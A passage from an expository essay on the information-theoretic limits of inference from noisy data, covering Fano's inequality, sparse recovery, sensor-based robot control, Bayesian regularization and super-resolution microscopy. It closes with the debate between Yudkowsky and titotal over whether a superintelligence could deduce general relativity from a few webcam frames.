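Scarlett and Cevher explain this result by counting the bits needed to remove the uncertainty that remains after the guess. Learning whether the guess is right provides at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, one must also learn which other hypothesis is true, which provides at most log₂ M bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + P(error) log₂ M bits on average. By the data processing inequality, it is also at least log₂ M − I, and combining the two bounds gives the result.

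With about a million hypotheses (M = 2²⁰) and 9 bits, the inequality gives 1 − 10/20, so at least half of all guesses are wrong. The true error rate depends on how the sensor delivers its bits:

- One sensor reveals the answer exactly 45 per cent of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. It delivers 9 bits on average, and the reasoner is wrong about 55 per cent of the time, close to Fano's limit.
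- Another sensor always reports which of 512 equal groups contains the answer. It also delivers 9 bits, but 2,048 hypotheses remain in the group, so the reasoner is wrong more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

The second sensor is much more useful if a rough answer will do. Suppose a guess counts as right when it names the correct block of 1,024 hypotheses, and each of the 512 groups consists of two such blocks. The reasoner is then right half the time. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for approximate answers, which divides M by the largest number of hypotheses that one guess can cover. Here the division gives 1,024 blocks, or 10 bits of uncertainty, and the lower limit on the error falls to zero.

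A low bit rate protects a large secret much better than one important fact, because very few bits are enough when there are few possibilities. For a single yes-or-no question, the simple form of the inequality gives no useful limit, but a sharper form shows that someone with half a bit of information must be wrong at least 11 per cent of the time. If "yes" and "no" correspond to two steady signal levels of equal strength and opposite sign, 55 readings from the slow sensor are enough to choose correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the sensor takes them in under three seconds.

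The same method gives the minimum number of measurements a search needs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 blood samples are infected, and each test pools some of the samples and shows whether any of them is infected. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of infected samples, so specifying one takes 77.8 bits. A test delivers at most 1 bit, so identifying the whole set with an error rate of 1 per cent takes at least about 76 tests. If each result is wrong 11 per cent of the time, a test delivers at most half a bit and the minimum doubles. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not lower these minimums, because it does not raise the maximum a test can deliver.

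### Finding the nonzero entries of a vector

A related problem arises when readings are weighted sums, as in many scanners. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, considers a list of p unknown numbers, of which only s are nonzero. Each reading adds up all p numbers with known random weights, plus Gaussian noise:

yᵢ = xᵢ · β + wᵢ

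Here β is the list of unknown numbers, xᵢ holds the weights for reading i, and wᵢ is noise with a variance of 1. The task is to determine from n readings exactly which entries of β are nonzero. Wainwright calls any rule for doing this a decoder.

Let m be the size of the smallest nonzero entry. Wainwright proves that no decoder is reliable, whatever its computing power, if

n < C′ log(p/s)/m²

for some constant C′. Halving the smallest entry therefore quadruples the number of readings below which reliable recovery is impossible. To prove the limit, Wainwright makes the problem easier by supposing that every nonzero entry equals m and that the decoder knows this. The only question left is which of the possible sets of s positions is the right one, and Fano's inequality shows that the decoder still fails too often. A decoder without this extra help can't do better.

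Wainwright also works out when the best decoder succeeds. This decoder tries every possible set of s positions and keeps the one that fits the readings best. It becomes reliable when n exceeds a constant multiple of the larger of s log(p/s) and log(p − s)/m², provided that (n − s)m² also grows without limit. Both results describe what happens as the problem grows large and leave the constants unspecified, so they show how the number of readings must scale but not exactly how many a particular scanner needs.

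### Limits on what a robot can do

Many tasks do not require knowing the full state of the world. A robot crossing a room needs only to find a clear path, so it may do well with a poor sensor. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) therefore bounds how well a robot can perform a given task, rather than how accurately it can estimate the state.

For a single decision, their bound depends on two numbers. One is q, the best average reward that a robot can get without using its sensor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is I, the information that the sensor delivers about the state. No control program can achieve an average reward R above q unless

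R log₂(R/q) + (1 − R) log₂((1 − R)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

If a robot succeeds half the time without a sensor, a sensor that delivers 0.1 bits can raise its success rate to at most 68 per cent. For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the bound to the last step and work backwards. The bound holds for a neural network of any size and any amount of computing power.

They tested the bounds on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot has five steps to reach a goal without falling into lava, and its sensor sometimes reports the wrong position. A plan that ignores the sensor works well, since moving left once and then right twice reaches the goal from every starting point. This plan earns an average total reward of 3.425. When the sensor reports positions at random, the upper bound is 3.5, so the plan is within about 2 per cent of the best any program could do.

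The second task is to follow a falling ball by moving along the ground. The ball is equally likely to drift left or right, so no plan that ignores the sensor does well. Majumdar and colleagues used a standard controller that estimates the ball's path from noisy readings and plans ahead. As they increased the noise, the controller's performance stayed below the bound and declined in a similar way to it. With a noiseless sensor, the controller did better than the bound allows for a sensor at their standard noise level. This proves that no controller could make up for that much noise.

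In the third task, a robot must drive past six randomly placed obstacles using a sensor that measures distances along a set of rays. The robot chooses one of ten preset paths, and its reward is the probability of avoiding a collision. With only five rays, that probability is at most 0.79, with 95 per cent confidence. A neural network with 50 rays achieved about 0.86. If the sensor model is accurate, no program limited to five rays can match that result, however well designed it is.

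These bounds can be far too loose when a robot controls its surroundings well. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, trace the problem to how the earlier method calculates mutual information, which assumes the spread of states that would occur without feedback from the sensor. A car with no feedback may end up anywhere, so a position sensor seems to deliver a lot of information. The sensor delivers less when the car is steered well, because the car stays near its route.

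Pacelli and Theodorou use this to derive a new bound on cost, where a lower cost means better control. If a controller achieves some cost J, the states can spread only so widely, which limits how much information the sensor can deliver. That limit in turn sets a minimum cost, and no controller can achieve a J below it. The bound is the value of J at which J equals this minimum.

The first test of the new lower bound used a simple linear system whose best possible cost is known exactly. The bound reached more than half of that cost when the sensor noise had a standard deviation of about 2, and more than 80 per cent at about 10. The second test simulated a car following a figure-eight route, with a sensor that measures its position but not its heading. At a low noise level of 0.1, the new bound was about 10 per cent of the cost of a standard controller. A version that used the uncontrolled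 spread of states gave a negative bound, which is uninformative because the cost can't be negative. When the sensor is good, there is still a wide gap between the new bound and the standard controller's cost, and nobody yet knows how much of it a better controller could close.

### Information that is hard to compute

Mutual information does not take computing time into account. Two encrypted messages can look equally random even though one contains no information about the original text and the other determines it completely.

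The first is a message encrypted with a *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message, which the sender adds to it letter by letter. The encrypted version of a five-letter word could have come from HELLO, MARCH or any other five letters, because exactly one key links each of them to the encrypted text. All keys are equally likely, so seeing the encrypted text doesn't change the odds between these words. Apart from the message's length, the mutual information between the message and the encrypted text is zero, and no amount of computing can help. This holds only if the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused. If the sender encrypts two messages with the same key, subtracting one encrypted text from the other cancels the key and leaves information about both messages.

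An ordinary cipher uses a short key to encrypt a long message. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and for a long English text, almost certainly only the right one produces readable English. The encrypted text therefore determines the message once it exceeds a length called the unicity distance. But a computer trying a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The message is protected because no faster method is known, though nobody has proved that one is impossible for the ciphers in common use.

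Some statistical problems have a similar gap between what the data determine and what the known fast algorithms can find. Wainwright's best decoder is slow because, with 1,000 entries of which 10 are nonzero, it would have to try about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of nonzero entries. The Lasso, a standard fast alternative, looks for a good fit to the readings while keeping the sum of the entries' absolute values small. Wainwright finds that when nonzero entries are rare enough and their smallest size shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of nonzero entries, the Lasso needs about as many readings as the best decoder, up to a constant factor, so the slower search gains little.

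If instead a fixed fraction of the entries is nonzero and their size does not shrink, the best decoder needs a number of readings proportional to p, but the Lasso fails with fewer than 2s log(p − s). For a million entries of which 100,000 are nonzero, that threshold is about 2.7 million readings, and it grows faster than p. Wainwright asked whether some other fast method could do as well as the best decoder. Ordinary least squares can in this case, so the gap between the Lasso and the best decoder came from the choice of algorithm. With two million readings, least squares estimates each entry to within about a thousandth of the noise in a single reading, which makes the nonzero entries easy to identify.

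Other improvements are smaller. Advani and Ganguli studied the same kind of weighted-sum problem when the number of readings is comparable to the number of unknowns. A common approach is to choose the most probable answer given the readings and the prior. They derived fast algorithms that matched the accuracy of this approach with up to 20 per cent less data.

The gap is larger when searching for a hidden group in a network. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people is acquainted, and then 100 people chosen at random are all made to know one another. Groups in which everyone knows everyone else rarely exceed about 35 people by chance, so the data determine the hidden group almost with certainty. However, the standard fast algorithms need a group comparable in size to the square root of the number of people, or about 1,000. Slower searches can find smaller groups,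 but the time they take grows faster than any fixed power of the number of people. As with ordinary ciphers, nobody has proved that no fast method exists, so a better algorithm might find the group without any new data.

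## What prior knowledge and chosen measurements can recover

A reasoner can recover a pattern far below the noise only if it already knows something about the answer or takes a different measurement.

### Tikhonov regularization

The standard way to add knowledge to a linear inverse problem carries the name of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Instead of the x that fits the reading best, it looks for the x that minimises

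||Ax − y||² + a||x||²

where A is the sensor. The first term grows as the fit gets worse, the second grows with the size of x, and the positive number a sets the balance between them. The method therefore assumes that if two answers fit about equally well, the smaller one is more believable.

For a pattern with singular value s, the minimum is at

x = [s²/(s² + a)] × (y/s)

Here y/s is plain division, which amplifies the noise. The fraction in front of it, the *filter factor*, lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when s² is much larger than a, so strong patterns pass almost unchanged. When s² is much smaller than a, the factor is close to 0, and the method shrinks the pattern and its noise almost to nothing.

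Bayes' theorem gives a meaning to the number a. Suppose the prior distribution for the size of each pattern is Gaussian with mean zero and variance v, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, show that the mean of the posterior distribution, which describes what the reasoner should believe after the reading, is a Tikhonov-type estimate. The matching value of a is σ²/v, so the estimate shrinks more when the reading is noisier or the prior is narrower.

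The Bayesian version also gives the remaining uncertainty. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance. The prior supplies a precision of 1/v and the reading adds s²/σ², so the remaining variance is 1/(1/v + s²/σ²). *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) interprets the filter factor as the reading's share of the total precision, and warns against treating it as the share of the answer that came from the data.

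### How much a perfect Bayesian learns

For example, a sensor might have three patterns with singular values of 1, 0.01 and 0.001. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and each pattern has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, then a is 0.0001.

| Singular value | Typical error of plain division | Filter factor | Variance left | Information delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 6.6 bits |
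| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 bits |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.007 bits |

The reading determines the first pattern almost completely and halves the variance of the second. For the third, even a perfect Bayesian estimate stays close to the prior. If that part of the reading is 0.012, plain division gives 12, while the Bayesian estimate is 0.12. Using the prior cuts the typical error from 10 to about 1, but ignoring the sensor and always answering zero gives an error within half a per cent of that.

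No method has a smaller average squared error under these assumptions, so a more intelligent reasoner with the same prior could not improve on the last row without more data. Averaging 10,000 independent readings would reduce the noise to 0.0001 and raise the third filter factor from 0.01 to 0.99.

In severe problems, the estimate shifts abruptly from relying on the data to repeating the prior. For the copper rod at t = 0.1, with noise of 0.001 and a prior variance of 1 for each pattern, the filter factor is 98 per cent for pattern 7, 73 per cent for pattern 8, 8 per cent for pattern 9 and 0.2 per cent for pattern 10. *Optimal low-rank approximations of Bayesian linear inverse problems* (2014) notes that the data often add to the prior in only a few of the many directions in which the unknown could vary.

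### Sparsity

A Gaussian prior of this kind only limits how large each pattern is likely to be. Other knowledge is much more restrictive. For example, an astronomer who photographs a dark patch of sky expects only a few points of light. A list of numbers is k-sparse if at most k of them are nonzero. The reasoner doesn't need to know which ones are nonzero.

Suppose two sensors measure a list of 1,000 numbers. One gives the sum of the numbers. The other multiplies each number by its position in the list and gives the sum of the results. Two readings cannot determine 1,000 unknowns in general. But if we already know that only one number is nonzero, and the readings are 4 and 2,948, that number must be 4 and its position must be 2,948/4, or 737.

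The answer is reliable only if the readings are accurate and the assumption is true. If the first reading is 1 per cent too high, the calculation gives position 730. If the list contains a 2 at position 474 and another 2 at position 1,000, the readings are still exactly 4 and 2,948, so a reasoner who assumes a single nonzero number will find a wrong answer that fits the readings perfectly.

For larger k, two k-sparse lists differ in at most 2k places, so the readings determine the list if the only list in the null space with 2k or fewer nonzero entries is the list of zeros. Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport note in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (2011) that 2k well-chosen readings are enough when there is no noise. *Compressed sensing* extends the idea to noisy readings by using random weighted sums, as in Wainwright's problem. Reliable recovery then takes a number of readings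 proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the length of the list. For a million numbers of which 100 are nonzero, k log(n/k) is about 920.

Most photographs can be closely approximated as a sum of relatively few suitable patterns, which is also why image files compress so well. Other kinds of prior knowledge reduce the number of readings needed in the same way. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) measures how varied the likely objects are by counting the small balls needed to cover nearly all of the prior probability. Every algorithm needs a number of readings at least proportional to the logarithm of that count, divided by a factor that grows slowly with the signal-to-noise ratio. A reasoner with a narrow prior can therefore manage with few readings, but no algorithm can go below the minimum for a given prior.

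### Telling close points apart

Light spreads as it passes through a lens, so the image of a star is a small disc with faint rings around it. In the nineteenth century the English physicist Lord Rayleigh proposed that two points are just resolved when the centre of one disc falls on the first dark ring of the other. At that distance the brightness dips by about 20 per cent between the two peaks. Liu and Ammari (2022) note in *A mathematical theory of super-resolution and two-point resolution* that Rayleigh based the rule on the human eye and valued it for its simplicity. A camera can detect a much smaller dip. Someone who knew the exact shape of the disc and had a noiseless image could locate two points however close they were.

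*Super-resolution* means resolving points that are closer together than Rayleigh's limit, which is π/Ω for an instrument that passes frequencies up to Ω. *The recoverability limit for superresolution via sparsity* (Demanet and Nguyen, 2014) studies how well any method can do this from noisy data. It considers k points on a line, at unknown positions on a grid finer than Rayleigh's limit. The super-resolution factor, SRF, is Rayleigh's limit divided by the grid spacing, so it measures the gain in resolution being sought. The task is to find the strength of each point when the noise has a total size of at most σ.

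Demanet and Nguyen prove that the minimax error, which is the worst-case error of the best possible estimator, scales as

SRF^(2k−1) × σ

The number of points appears in the exponent, so each extra point multiplies the error by SRF². The table gives the value of this expression for σ = 0.0001 and the gain in resolution at which it reaches 0.1.

| Number of points | Error at SRF = 10 | SRF at which the error is 0.1 |
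|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2.7 |

If each point has a strength of about 1, an error of 0.1 is tolerable and an error of 10 makes the answer useless. These figures leave out constants that Demanet and Nguyen do not determine. The inequalities they prove imply that, at SRF = 10, the worst-case error is at least about 0.003 for two points and 0.13 for three. The error's growth with the number of points is better established than its size in any one case.

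This growth occurs because different groups of points can produce almost the same signal. For example, suppose one group has a point of strength 1 at position 0 and a point of strength 3 at position 2, and another has a point of strength 3 at position 1 and a point of strength 1 at position 3. Both groups have a total strength of 4, the same centre and the same spread. On a grid ten times finer than Rayleigh's limit, their signals differ by at most 0.031 at any frequency the instrument passes, which is less than 1 per cent of their total strength. With more points, two groups can match in more respects, and their signals differ even less.

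Demanet and Nguyen's upper bound on the error comes from an estimator that searches for the smallest set of points that fits the data to within the noise. They note that nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can match this estimator in general, so better algorithms may bring practical methods closer to the limit. The limit also applies to the worst case, so points that are well separated or have other helpful structure can be much easier to recover.

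A different way to put the question is to ask how far apart points must be. Liu and Zhang (2019), in *A mathematical theory of computational resolution limit in one dimension*, define a limit for counting n points that need not lie on a grid. It is the smallest separation at which no set of fewer than n points fits the image to within the noise. They show that it scales as

(1/Ω) × (σ/m)^(1/(2n−2))

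where m is the strength of the weakest point. To find the positions reliably as well, the points must be farther apart, and the exponent becomes 1/(2n−1). Halving the distance at which someone can still count the points requires noise 4 times lower for two points, 16 times lower for three and about 262,000 times lower for ten.

Liu and Ammari later improved the constants. Their upper and lower bounds on the counting limit still differ by a factor of about 23, but for two points they find the exact value:

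4 arcsin(√(σ/m))/Ω

This is smaller than Rayleigh's limit when the weaker point is more than twice as strong as the noise. If that point is 100 times as strong as the noise, a suitable algorithm can distinguish two points separated by about one-eighth of Rayleigh's limit. The limit is therefore easy to beat for two points, but this becomes much harder as more points are close together.

Liu, He and Ammari (2023) prove in *A mathematical theory of resolution limits for super-resolution of positive sources* that knowing brightness cannot be negative does not improve how the resolution limit scales with the noise. In the example above, both groups consist of positive points, so this knowledge rules out neither. It does improve some algorithms. But two positive points can be a harder case, because two waves that are out of step with each other are easier to tell apart than two that are in step.

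### Where a good prior comes from

A prior can help a great deal, so it matters how a reasoner gets one. In *Learning the optimal Tikhonov regularizer for inverse problems*, Alberti, De Vito and colleagues (2021) study a general form of Tikhonov's method that shrinks the estimate towards a chosen centre by different amounts in different directions. The centre and amounts that give the smallest average squared error depend only on the mean of the unknown objects and on their covariance, which describes how their parts vary together, and not on the sensor.

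The mean and covariance can therefore be estimated from earlier examples. Alberti and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the extra error from using m examples instead of the true values shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, and that describing the objects in finer detail does not make the learning harder. In a simulated noise-removal task, estimating the mean and covariance from examples of the objects alone worked better than training on pairs of objects and readings. Similarly, someone who has studied many sharp photographs of streets can apply what they learned to blurred photographs from an unfamiliar camera, as long as they know how the camera blurs.

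But in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, Tachella and Davies (2026) point out that a method trained on accurate examples is limited to problems someone has essentially solved already. In medicine and microscopy, researchers often obtain such examples with longer exposures or more radiation, and these examples may differ from what the instrument records in normal use.

Noise is the smaller obstacle to learning a prior from poor readings. Suppose a thermometer with a noise variance of 1 takes one reading in each of many rooms, and the readings have a variance of 26. The temperatures must then have a variance of 25, even though no single temperature is known exactly. More generally, Tachella and Davies show that if the noise distribution is known and meets a condition that Gaussian noise satisfies, the distribution of the noisy readings determines the distribution of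 the clean ones. The result doesn't give the number of readings needed, which can be very large.

The null space is a more serious obstacle. If a sensor measures only a + b, no learning algorithm can determine from its readings whether a is usually larger than b, even with a billion readings from different pairs. Tachella, Chen and Davies (2022), in *Sensing Theorems for Unsupervised Learning in Linear Inverse Problems*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem because reconstructing the objects requires a model of them, which must itself be learned from reconstructed objects.

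One way around the problem is to use several sensors with different null spaces, each measuring different objects. The other is to use a known symmetry. If shifting a typical image sideways gives another typical image, then a fixed sensor that misses the left edge of one image will record the same kind of content in the middle of another.

Tachella and colleagues work out how many measurements of each object this requires. Suppose each object consists of 1,000 numbers but follows a model with only 20 degrees of freedom. With ten sensors, more than 120 measurements per object are enough for almost every choice of sensors, and fewer than 100 are never enough. With one sensor and a known symmetry under shifts that wrap around at the ends, more than 42 measurements are enough for almost every sensor. If the known symmetry is under reflection instead, the guarantee requires more than 541. These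 figures assume unlimited data without noise.

Symmetry does not help recover what a sensor misses if the sensor has the same symmetry. If a camera blurs every part of an image in the same way and removes some fine patterns completely, it removes them from shifted images too. A program cannot learn what the missing patterns look like from any number of that camera's images, although it might learn from a few sharp images taken elsewhere.

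### When the prior is wrong

A wrong prior does the most damage where the reading is weakest. The third pattern in the table has a singular value of 0.001, and the noise is 0.01. If the pattern's true size is 5 but the Bayesian expects something between about −2 and 2, the reading won't reveal the error, because the pattern contributes only 0.005 to it, half the typical noise. On average, the Bayesian will estimate 0.05 and give a 95 per cent range of roughly −1.9 to 2.0. That range excludes the true value, even though the prior is the only mistake in the calculation.

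Knapik and colleagues study this problem for mildly ill-posed sensors. They examine how often a range that should contain the truth with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent, does contain it as the data become more precise. Their main example is recovering a function from a noisy record of its running total, which is the same task as calculating speed from position.

The reliability of the ranges depends on how smooth the prior expects the function to be. If the prior favours functions much smoother than the true one, the ranges are too narrow and in the wrong place, and the proportion that contain the truth can fall to zero. If it favours rougher functions, the ranges nearly always contain the truth, and they are wider than necessary but usually of the right order of magnitude. When the true smoothness is uncertain, it is therefore safer to underestimate it than to overestimate it.

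*Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) finds the same pattern in extremely ill-posed problems, and calls the effect of too smooth a prior "disastrous". In such problems, readers cannot rely on a reconstruction's error bars unless they have an independent reason to trust the prior.

### Choosing each measurement in turn

The discussion so far assumes that the readings are fixed. A reasoner could instead choose each measurement based on the earlier ones, as a player chooses questions in twenty questions. Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that, for sparse signals, this does not in general give a great advantage.

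In their setting, an experimenter has a budget of m measurements to find a k-sparse list of n numbers. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the numbers plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The experimenter may choose any weights whose squares add up to at most 1, a limit that represents a fixed amount of energy per measurement.

An experimenter who chooses random weights in advance uses most of the energy to measure entries that are zero. It seems better to use half the budget to locate the nonzero entries and the other half to measure only those. If the search always succeeded, the average squared error would fall by a factor of roughly n/(2k), where n is the number of entries and k is the number that are nonzero. For a million entries of which 100 are nonzero, that factor is 5,000.

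Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that no strategy can achieve this for every sparse list. For any adaptive strategy and any way of processing the results, however slow, there is a k-sparse list for which the squared error, averaged over the n entries, is at least

(1/33) × kσ²/m

If the weights are random and chosen in advance, a fast algorithm can keep the error to at most a constant times (k log n)σ²/m, given enough measurements. Ignoring constants, adaptive measurement can therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most a factor of log n, which is about 14 for a million numbers.

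The hardest lists have nonzero entries about √(n/m) times as large as the noise. If the experimenter spreads the total budget of m units of energy evenly, each position gets m/n, and an entry of this size is about as strong as the noise. The experimenter can concentrate on a position only after finding some evidence that it matters, and by then the budget is nearly gone. If each position independently has a probability of k/n of holding an entry exactly √(n/m) times as large as the noise, every strategy misclassifies at least k/2 positions on average.

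Adapting measurements to earlier results helps much more when the nonzero entries are stronger. Arias-Castro and colleagues simulated a list of 512 numbers with one nonzero entry and a budget of 128 measurements. Two adaptive methods used 64 measurements to find the entry and 64 to measure it. For weak entries, they were about as inaccurate as a method with weights fixed in advance. Once the entry passed a threshold, their error dropped rapidly to nearly the level possible for someone who knew the position from the start. When the entry has been located correctly, 64 measurements of it reduce the error variance to 1/64 of the noise variance. Spreading 128 random measurements over all 512 positions would leave the error variance at about 4 times the noise variance, which is 256 times as large.

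Adaptive measurement can also help in the worst case for a different task. *Global Convergence of Adaptive Sensing for Principal Eigenvector Estimation* (2025) studies how to find the direction in which a stream of noisy d-dimensional data varies most, when the experimenter may take only two measurements per item. With other quantities held fixed, the best adaptive error grows as d², while the error without adaptation grows at least as fast as d³. With 100 dimensions, that is a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants.

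In other cases, adapting makes no difference. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that if the prior and the noise are Gaussian with known covariances, the measured values do not affect which measurement is best to take next. As the table of three patterns shows, the remaining variance depends on the singular values and the noise but not on the reading, so a good planner could write down the whole sequence of measurements in advance. If the covariance is uncertain, the results carry information about it, and adapting becomes useful.

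Skill in choosing measurements helps most when the signal is strong enough to give early clues, or when the first results reveal something about the structure of the problem. In the sparse case, it cannot recover a weak signal from only a few measurements.

### Microscopes that changed the experiment

Arias-Castro's experimenter can choose the weights but not the kind of instrument. Fluorescence microscopy shows what changing the experiment itself can achieve. Biologists attach glowing molecules to the parts of a cell they want to see. An ordinary visible-light microscope blurs each molecule into a spot about 250 nanometres wide, and dozens of molecules may lie within one spot. Many structures in a cell are only a tenth of that width.

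The super-resolution bounds show that an algorithm could do little with a single image of this kind. By Demanet and Nguyen's expression, a tenfold gain in resolution multiplies the noise by 10¹⁹ in the worst case when ten molecules lie close together along a line, compared with only 10 for a single molecule.

One successful method uses molecules that switch on and off. The experimenter adjusts the light so that only a few glow at any time and their spots usually don't overlap. A computer finds the centre of each spot and combines the positions from thousands of frames into one picture. The spots are as wide as ever, but the centre of a spot is much easier to determine than the detail inside it. If the photons from one molecule scatter with a standard deviation of 100 nanometres, the average position of 1,000 photons is accurate to about 3 nanometres. In practice, background light and movement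 increase the error, typically to between 10 and 20 nanometres.

Another method scans the sample with a focused beam surrounded by a second, ring-shaped beam that stops molecules from glowing. Only molecules near the centre still emit light, so the microscope can locate the source of the light to within much less than the width of the focused beam. Eric Betzig, Stefan Hell and William Moerner won the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on these techniques.

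Both methods make neighbouring molecules glow at different times, which produces readings that depend on details an ordinary image leaves out. Inventing the methods took considerable intelligence, but using them also requires suitable molecules, control over the lasers and a sample that stays still for long enough. A reasoner with only the original blurred image could understand all of this and still be unable to separate the molecules.

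## The argument over what a superintelligence could infer from a few images

The dispute among writers on AI over how much a greater intelligence could infer from a few readings goes back to *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the sky start to change, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The changes form a string of bits aimed at the Earth.

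People soon notice that the string consists of groups of 32 bits, that neighbouring groups are similar, and that the pattern nearly repeats every 512 groups, as it would in a picture sent row by row. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

After years of work, two theories remain. The picture either shows objects in five-dimensional space or encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by simple rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, teachers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the other 224. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and it is consistent with the five-dimensional objects having moved slightly. A third shows how the objects accelerate, and a fourth adds little. The scientists have therefore worked out much of an alien physics from three frames.

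The story is an allegory in which humanity stands for an AI and the slow, less intelligent aliens for its makers. It later inspired contests in decoding unknown files. After the story, Yudkowsky claims that in the real world, a superintelligence that reasons by Bayes' theorem and is watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory that mass curves space and time, "under direct consideration" by the third frame. It might still rank Newton's theory higher. The first frame might even be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

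Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what anyone can deduce. On average, each additional bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the reasoner considers possible. But he argues that the limit can be very high, so a reasoner could still deduce a great deal from finite data.

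The arithmetic supports him on this point. In principle, 4,194,304 bits can single out one possibility among 2^4,194,304, a number with more than 1.2 million digits. Finding one theory among a hundred million takes only about 27 bits, as Yudkowsky notes in *Einstein's Arrogance*. A page of text defining Einstein's equations might take 25,000 bits, while an uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has more than seven million. A webcam therefore delivers plenty of bits, but very few of them may depend on which theory of gravity is true.

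### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky compares the scientists in the story with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program p that is L(p) bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L(p)), so each extra bit halves its weight. The total weight behind some data x is

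M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p))

where the sum covers all programs whose output begins with x. As data arrive, the method discards every program that has made a wrong prediction, and the rest vote on the next bit according to their weights.

If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the data never rule it out, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−1,000). Each time the method gives the bit that actually comes next a probability of one half or less, M(x) falls by at least half. This can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the data continue. No computer can carry out the method, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever produce an output. The method serves as a standard for measuring real reasoners, and human scientists fall far short of it.

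As with the sum sensor, data that fit two theories equally well don't change the odds between them, even for this ideal reasoner. If two programs produce the same pixels and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one remains 1,024 times more probable no matter how many frames the reasoner sees.

To produce the actual pixels, a program that uses the laws of physics must also specify the apple, the light, the camera and their place in the universe. A program that moves a red patch down the grid at a constant acceleration needs none of these details. Detailed images give physics some advantage, because one account of light can explain the shadows, the reflections and the distortion near the edges. But that evidence is about light, and it may not determine the law of gravity.

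### The reply from a physicist

In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* In the reply, titotal grants that a single image rules out a vast number of possible worlds, and that two frames in which the apple has turned slightly could reveal that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. Markings near the centre of the red patch would move farther than those near its edge, and some would disappear on one side while others appeared on the other. With a third frame, titotal agrees, an AI could see that motion can speed up.

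After that, titotal argues, the returns diminish quickly because successive frames are highly correlated. Once the AI is confident that the apple falls at a constant acceleration, it can predict most of the next frame. Extra pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on provides hardly more information than a toy camera.

Three frames are too few to test even this simple law, because any three heights recorded at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration exactly. The fourth frame is the first that could contradict the law.

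Many theories also explain the fall equally well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might speed up naturally unless something stops them. To explain the fall by an attraction between masses, the AI has to assume an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side accelerate at the same rate and don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract. titotal concludes that a preference for simple theories would count against Newton's theory of gravity here.

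The shape of the blade of grass depends on its weight and stiffness, and a photograph shows neither. A blade twice as heavy and twice as stiff would bend the same way, and so would a blade twice as stiff in gravity twice as strong. To separate these quantities, someone has to take a new measurement, either by weighing the grass or by bending it with a known force.

titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and a field of grass, and revealed near the end that both came from computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither theory of gravity. A reasoner that deduced general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the process that produced them. Real photographs could contain traces of optics that the software leaves out, so the trick doesn't settle the question for them. It does show that an AI must also consider the possibility that an image is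 artificial.

### Effects too small for a webcam

Much of the reply concerns size. Under Newton's law, two apples of 0.1 kilograms placed half a metre apart accelerate towards each other at

a = Gm/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s²

where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of one apple and r the distance. The acceleration in titotal's post is about ten times too small, because it leaves out the division of the force by the apple's mass. In ten seconds each apple moves about 1.3 nanometres. With nothing else acting on them, they would meet after about 30 hours, and not after the five days given in the post.

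The correction does not change the conclusion. If one pixel covers a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the two apples. Averaging many videos would not remove all of this disturbance, because placing two apples together may alter the airflow so that it steadily draws them towards each other. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in 1798 with a sensitive torsion balance that he built and shielded from draughts.

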